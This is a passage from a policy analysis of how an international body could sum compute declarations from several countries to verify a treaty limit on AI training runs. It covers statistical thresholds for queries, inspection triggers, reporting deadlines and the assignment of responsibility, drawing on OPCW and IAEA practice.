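| 5. Query a difference that is too large | The OPCW's discrepancy letters |
| 6. Decide whether to inspect | IAEA special inspections and the OPCW's random selection of sites |

### One identifier and one period

The developer would register the run before it starts and give the run's identifier to every data centre it uses. Each host state would then include the identifier in its declaration, much as a fuel factory should report a cylinder under the sender's batch name. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that the sender give the receiver everything the receiver needs to report on time, and a developer would have the same duty to its data centres.

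Without an identifier, the body would have to guess which shares belong together. If each of the five countries declared three unnamed shares, there would be 3⁵ = 243 ways to pick one from each, and more if some countries might not have taken part in the run.

Advance registration is already a common idea. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require an authority's approval before training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require states to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins and to include the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. To add up compute, the body would need only the estimate and a list of sites.

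If the developer trains the model further next year, that work needs its own identifier and a reference to the original. Otherwise it would look like a small new run. A developer could still cheat by registering one run of 11 as two runs of 5.5. The identifier would not expose this, though snapshots of the model or matching traffic logs might.

A shipment that spans the year end can make two correct chemical trade declarations disagree, but when a training run spans it, yearly reporting can hide a violation. If the run in the illustration starts in mid-November and the states report by calendar year, about half of the compute falls into each year, and neither yearly total comes near 10. States should therefore declare the cumulative compute since the run began, all up to the same moment, such as midnight UTC on the last day of the month.

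They also need one counting rule. The institute's draft proposes counting operations either unconverted or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever gives the higher figure. This would settle the dispute over number formats, but not the one over synthetic data.

### Adding the shares

The three exact figures add up to 9.2. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is:

√(0.41² + 0.31² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.55

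This is 6 per cent of 9.2, less than the 10 per cent for each state, because independent errors partly cancel out.

D and E together could add from 0 to 2, so even without measurement errors the total could be between 9.2 and 11.2. The declarations give the body no basis for entering 0.5 for each and getting a total of 10.2.

An entry of "<30 tonnes" in chemical trade makes it harder to compare two states' declarations, but when shares are added together, the uncertainty grows with every state that makes such an entry. Eleven states that each truthfully report "below 1" could together host a run that exceeds the limit, and the body would have no exact figures to add.

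The declaration threshold should therefore apply to the whole run. Once a developer has registered a run that might come near the limit, each host state should declare its exact share, however small. States often break this rule in the chemical trade when they apply a national threshold to each company. If states insist on a minimum to save paperwork, it should be small compared with the measurement error. With a minimum of 0.05, five states could leave out at most 0.25 in total, less than half the standard error of the sum.

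Exemptions for small groups of chips create the same problem inside a country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses excluding from further monitoring data centres too small for large training runs, but warns that progress in distributed training may make small clusters useful in combination. The institute's draft exempts clusters with computing capacity up to that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its drafters calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, if the true figure is 0.9, about 73 exempt clusters could perform D's whole share in 90 days. The chips would cost roughly $37 million at the drafters' price of about $500,000 per cluster.

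To prevent this, the draft counts small clusters as one if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. Sites that exchange results only every few hundred steps could easily stay below the bandwidth limit. They would still meet the second condition, but someone would have to find out that they were cooperating.

### Comparing the sum with the developer's total

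The developer's total exceeds the sum of the exact shares by 1.8. As with two plants that weigh the same cylinder, the standard error of the difference combines the errors of both figures:

√(0.55² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.78

The gap is therefore 2.3 standard errors. If A, B and C had hosted the entire run and everyone had declared honestly, a gap this large would occur about one time in 50. The body sends a query whenever a gap exceeds two standard errors, so it sends one here.

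A shipper-receiver difference involves two plants, and each can check its own scale. Here one side of the comparison is a sum of the states' shares, so the gap suggests that a share is missing or too low but doesn't show which state to ask.

The result also depends on whether the errors are independent. If A, B and C all followed the same guidance and it made their figures wrong in the same proportion, their errors would not cancel, and the standard error of their sum would be 0.92 instead of 0.55. The gap would then equal only 1.7 standard errors, so the body would send no query.

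In this illustration, the developer has also declared a figure above the limit, and so reported its own possible violation. An honest developer might do this after misjudging how much compute the run would need. A dishonest one would declare 9.5, leaving a gap of only 0.3. The comparison can expose a false declaration by either the state or the developer if the other is honest, but not if the two have agreed on what to leave out.

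The body should therefore ask D and E for exact figures whenever the possible range of the total reaches the limit, even if the body has not found a gap. Here the range is 9.2 to 11.2, which reaches the limit.

### False alarms and missed omissions

With a threshold of two standard errors, about 5 of every 100 honest comparisons lead to a query. With a standard error of 0.78, the body queries only gaps above 1.56. If a state leaves out a share of 1, the gap will be about 1 on average, and the body will miss the omission unless measurement errors push the gap past 1.56, which happens in only 24 per cent of cases.

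| Threshold (illustration) | Queries per 100 honest comparisons | Chance of catching an omitted share of 1 | Chance of catching an omitted share of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error (0.78) | 32 | 61% | 94% |
| 2 standard errors (1.56) | 5 | 24% | 71% |
| 3 standard errors (2.34) | 0.3 | 4% | 33% |

At the middle threshold, the omitted share would have to be about 2.8, more than a quarter of the limit, to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

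If cheating is rare, most queries would go to honest parties. Suppose 5 of 100 comparisons involve an omitted share of 1. With a threshold of two standard errors, the body would send five or six queries. Four or five would be false alarms, and about one would concern a real omission. The body should therefore treat queries as routine and avoid wording that sounds like an accusation.

The body could probably set a lower threshold for queries than for inspections, because there are few very large runs. By the institute's estimate, developers had trained a total of 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The OPCW, by contrast, compares more than 800 chemical transfers above its threshold every year. If the body had to check 100 runs a year, a threshold of one standard error would produce about 32 unnecessary queries, which a small office could handle. The workload would be harder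 to manage if the number of large runs grew quickly.

Better measurements would let the body catch more omissions without adding false alarms. If everyone halved their errors, the body could keep the threshold at two standard errors and catch 71 per cent of omitted shares of 1.

### What to ask, and what to withhold

D and E are the obvious states to ask first, because their entries leave room for up to 2. D answers 0.9 and E answers 0.8, which raises the sum to 10.9 and reduces the gap to the developer's total to 0.1, well within the measurement error.

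The OPCW's discrepancy letters show a state its trading partner's figure next to its own. A compute body should not copy this, because if D and E know that 1.8 is missing, they can agree on two answers that add up to 1.8 without checking any records. Their actual answers, which add up to 1.7, are good evidence only if neither knew the size of the gap.

The query should also ask for the chip-hours and utilisation behind each figure, because false answers are easy to make up. If D and E had both answered 0.2, the sum would have been 9.6, which looks legal, and the remaining gap of 1.4 would have been only 1.8 standard errors.

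Unlike the OPCW, the body should not accept a state's bare statement that it has found no error. It could require the state to list the records it checked and the data centres it contacted.

If a large gap remains after D and E reply, the next queries should go to A, B and C, and to the developer. Larger shares leave room for larger errors. A 20 per cent error in A's figure would amount to 0.8, as much as E's whole share.

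### Whether 10.9 exceeds 10

The declarations now agree, but the total is 0.9 above the limit. The body still has to decide whether measurement error could explain the excess, which depends on how the errors in the shares are related.

| Assumption (illustration) | Total | Standard error | Standard errors above the limit | Chance of so high a figure if the true total is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
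| The five states' errors are independent | 10.9 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 1 in 18 |
| Equal independent and shared errors | 10.9 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 1 in 7 |
| All five share one 10 per cent bias | 10.9 | 1.09 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |
| Independent errors, averaged with the developer's figure | 10.95 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 1 in 130 |

A shared bias is quite likely. If the developer refuses to disclose the chips' utilisation, all five states may assume the same 40 per cent. If the chips achieved only 36 per cent, every share would be about 11 per cent too high. Adding more states would not average out this error, just as weighing more cylinders on the same faulty scale would not correct the scale's error.

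In the last row, the body combines the states' sum with the developer's total, giving more weight to the more precise figure. Each figure's weight is the inverse of its variance:

weight = 1 ÷ standard error²

The two figures have almost the same standard error, so the average is close to the midpoint of 10.9 and 11.0. The average has a smaller standard error than either figure, which is why an excess that looked uncertain now appears clear.

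Averaging the two figures works only if they are independent. If the states took their utilisation from the developer's logs, averaging would make the result look more certain than it is, and the close agreement between 10.9 and 11.0 would be little evidence that either is right.

So the same declarations could support a finding that a state has committed a violation or that the total is too close to call. A treaty should specify in advance how the body will treat errors, because once a dispute arises, each government will prefer the row of the table that suits it.

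### Five possible inspection triggers

An inspection trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that entitles the body to inspect. Five conditions seem worth considering: an unanswered query, a gap that remains unexplained, a total whose error range includes the limit, a missing declaration, and random selection. The table applies the first four to variants of the illustration. There, a gap counts if it exceeds two standard errors, and the error range runs two standard errors either side of the states' sum.

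| Case (illustration) | Unanswered query | Unexplained gap | Error range includes the limit | Missing declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D ignores the query | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D falsely answers "none" | No | No | Yes | No |
| D and E both falsely answer "none" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D and the developer both conceal a share of 4; the other states declare 7 | No | No | No | Only if another record shows D's role |
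| An honest run of 9.5 | No | Usually no | Yes | No |

An unanswered query is the fairest trigger for an inspection, because an honest state can always avoid it by replying. The OPCW has no such trigger for its discrepancy letters, which a state can leave open for years. But a dishonest state can also avoid this trigger by sending a false reply.

An unexplained gap reveals false replies only when they are large. If D alone answers "none", the gap is 1.0, or 1.3 standard errors. Even when the gap is large enough, the body does not know where to inspect. It would have to start by comparing the developer's list of sites with each state's records, whereas an IAEA inspector who doubts a shipment can start at the two plants involved.

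The error range is a more useful trigger, but it also affects honest developers. With independent errors and the same split between the five countries, the range includes the limit when the declared sum is between about 9.1 and 11.2. The body would accept totals below this band, inspect those within it, and treat those above it as violations. A developer that wanted to avoid inspection would stay below 9.1, so the practical limit would be about 9 per cent lower than the official one. If the errors could instead be a shared bias of 10 per cent, the band would begin at about 8.3.

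This drawback also gives developers a reason to keep better records, since those that do can train closer to the limit without a visit. The inspection should also aim to reduce the error. If the inspectors obtained reliable utilisation logs and brought each state's error down to 5 per cent, a sum of 10.9 would be 3.2 standard errors above the limit. If the logs instead showed that everyone had assumed too high a utilisation, the sum might fall below 10, which would clear the developer.

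A missing declaration can trigger an inspection only if the body knows the declaration was due. So every member should send one for each period, even if only to state that its chips took part in no registered run. Failing to send one would then be a breach in itself. A state that falsely reported no training would be harder to catch, and the body would need other evidence, such as an invoice from a customer abroad.

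The fourth case in the table is the most serious, because the true total is 11 but everyone sees a consistent 7. Random selection might find it. Suppose D spreads its share over five declared data centres, and the body inspects each declared site with a probability of one in ten each month. Over a three-month run, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

If D used a single site, the chance would be only 27 per cent. Splitting a run among small sites makes them harder to see from satellites but increases the chance that a random inspection will reach one of them. That chance increases only if the sites are declared, and inspectors would have to examine the chips' logs, because training and other work look the same to someone walking through a data centre.

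### Triggers in published proposals

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. The more detailed drafts rely on judgement, though, and none of the provisions below specifies how large a gap between compute figures would trigger an inspection.

Under the institute's draft, inspectors may visit a suspected site on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". A member state can request the visit, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors.

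The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block any inspection, including one on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The institute's draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites, so challenge inspections would matter most at hidden ones, and a veto would do the most damage there. A numerical trigger for inspections would help only if it took effect without a vote.

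*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is less specific. States would report the amounts and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware and promise to later negotiate a protocol for independent investigations. That negotiation would include the conditions for an inspection.

Governments may object to any automatic trigger for inspections. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' access, provides that the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the extra information that states supply. The agency can visit certain locations "on a selective basis" to check that they hold no undeclared nuclear material, as PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* shows. A state that wanted the same protection for its data centres could argue that inspecting automatically whenever a total exceeds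 9.1 is the mechanical checking that the protocol rules out.

One compromise would let the formula trigger a less burdensome measure than a visit. A total in the uncertain band might entitle the body to see chip-hour and utilisation logs at a secure office. The body would visit a site if the state refused to show the logs, if the logs contradicted the state's declaration, or if the site came up in a random draw. Most honest developers near the limit would then only have to show their logs.

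No existing agreement requires a state to answer even the first query. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the US-China dialogue and incident channel agreed in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no verification or enforcement mechanism.

### Deadlines shorter than a run

Annual declarations would come far too late, and even monthly reports like those states send the IAEA would be slow. At a steady pace, the run in the illustration reaches 7.3 on day 60, reaches the limit of 10 on day 83, and ends on day 90. If a reporting month closes on day 60 and states have another 30 days to report, as they do for nuclear material, the figures arrive on the last day of the run.

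The institute's draft would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The institute chose the shorter period because digital developments spread quickly, and it thinks even five days may be too long.

| Day of the run (illustration) | Event | Compute so far |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The reporting month closes | 7.3 |
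| 65 | Declarations are due | 7.9 |
| 66 | The body compares them and sends queries | 8.0 |
| 71 | Answers are due | 8.6 |
| 72 | Inspectors gain access | 8.7 |
| 83 | The run reaches the limit | 10.0 |

This leaves 11 days to act before the violation. But on day 60 the total is still legal, and the developer may intend to stop at 9.9. The body could only point out that the run will exceed the limit on day 83 at its current pace, and ask what the developer plans to do. If the developer had registered an estimate of 9.5, it would have to explain why the chips were on course for 10.9.

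The draft's other deadlines would not help with this. States update their chip registers every 90 days, which is as long as the run itself. They also announce chip transfers 14 days in advance, but a developer can bring another country into a run without a transfer by renting chips already there.

National authorities would probably struggle to answer within five days. In the chemical trade, they often need months because they have to request records from companies. A state could meet the deadline only if it already required data centres to record each run's chip-hours and utilisation under its identifier. A treaty could also allow more time for runs far below the limit, where a late answer does little harm.

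### Who sees the figures

Publishing the total can reveal confidential information. If a developer trains a model in only two countries, each government can subtract its own share from the total to find the other's. With five countries, A learns only that the other four performed 6.8 between them. The body could avoid most of this disclosure by announcing only whether a run is within the limit. For queries, it could replace state names with codes, as the OPCW does.

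Adding up the shares requires only an identifier, the dates, the chip-hours and a FLOP figure. This is much less than the full declarations of chip use that Baker and colleagues warn would expose a developer's secrets. Inspectors need the more sensitive records only when they have to check the FLOP figure.

Proposals differ on who should receive the compute figures. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that those responsible for AI hardware report its computation to both a national agency and an office in a new international agency. Later, the hardware would send its figures directly to that office. The office would then have a copy that the state had not edited, and could find errors that arise when national authorities compile their declarations. States might see this as "verification creep", which some governments already feared in the chemical trade.

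Under the institute's draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two governments need this to verify compliance for themselves. But D and E would be disclosing their data centres' work to both powers without any right to see the same information about the powers' own data centres. Smaller states might respond by reporting as little as the rules allow, and a threshold of "below 1" would make that easy.

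### Shares in countries outside the agreement

If D never joined the agreement, the body cannot require it to declare or answer a query, so the members' shares add up to 10.0. The developer's total is 1.0 higher, a difference of 1.3 standard errors, which would not normally lead to a query.

The body can improve on this if the developer is based in a member state, because that state can require the company to declare all its compute worldwide and list the countries involved. The body should then record D's share as unknown instead of zero. If the developer gives no figure for D, that share could be as large as D's known chip capacity allows, so the body should treat the run as possibly above the limit.

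D might also report voluntarily, as the nuclear-weapon states do for transfers of nuclear material. These figures would be welcome, but the body could not rely on receiving them every period or in the right format.

If both the developer and D are outside the agreement, nobody has to declare the total. The members then see only their own shares of the run, which has no registered identifier. They could refuse to host work without an identifier, which would at least keep their own chips out of such runs.

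The institute's draft addresses the problem mainly by limiting the supply of AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, and would be encouraged, but not obliged, to help detect dangerous AI activity in non-member states. Non-members could still rent chips in member states, where the body would monitor their use. The draft mentions a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. For totalling compute, allowing rentals is better than banning them, because the work then appears in a member's declaration.

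### Which state answers for the excess

No state has performed more than 4.1 of the 10.9 total, so none has exceeded the limit by itself. Even if everyone accepts the total, it shows only that the run broke the rule, not who is responsible for the extra 0.9.

One way to assign responsibility for exceeding the limit of 10 is to check whether the total would still have exceeded it without a given state's share. Without A, B or C, the total would have been clearly below 10. Without D it would have been exactly 10, and without E 10.1. By this test, A, B, C and D are each responsible for the whole excess and E for none of it, although E's share is only slightly smaller than D's. A small measurement error would be enough to change the result for D or E.

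Dividing the excess in proportion to the shares avoids this oddity. Each state would be responsible for about 8 per cent of its share, which is 0.34 for A and 0.07 for E. But A may have hosted exactly what the developer had announced, while E's data centre added chips in the final week. Blaming the state hosting the run when its total passed 10 would be no better, because all five sites were working at the same time.

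Under nuclear safeguards, one state is responsible for a cylinder of nuclear material at every moment of its journey, and responsibility passes to the next state at an agreed point. A training run spread across five countries has no handover point because it runs in all of them at once, so a treaty would need a rule for assigning responsibility.

Under the institute's draft, each state must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct a run above the threshold. This clearly covers the state where the developer is based, but it is less clear whether it covers a state whose data centre only rented out chips. The drafters consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and want each state to be responsible for what happens in its own jurisdiction. However, they discuss that case under the rules on restricted research, where each part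 of the activity can be illegal by itself, whereas a share of 0.9 is illegal only because of what happens elsewhere.

The simplest solution would be to split the duties. The developer's home state would be responsible for the total, since it can order the company to stop. Each host state would be responsible for reporting its own share accurately and for switching off its chips once the body tells it that the run has reached the limit. In the illustration, D and E would not be in violation if their exact figures were right, even though the run could not have reached 10.9 without their shares.

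Developers might respond by registering their runs through a subsidiary in a country with lax oversight, much as shipowners use flags of convenience. The treaty could assign each run to the state from which the company is actually managed, but two governments may disagree about which state that is, and the body would need an answer before the first declaration arrives.
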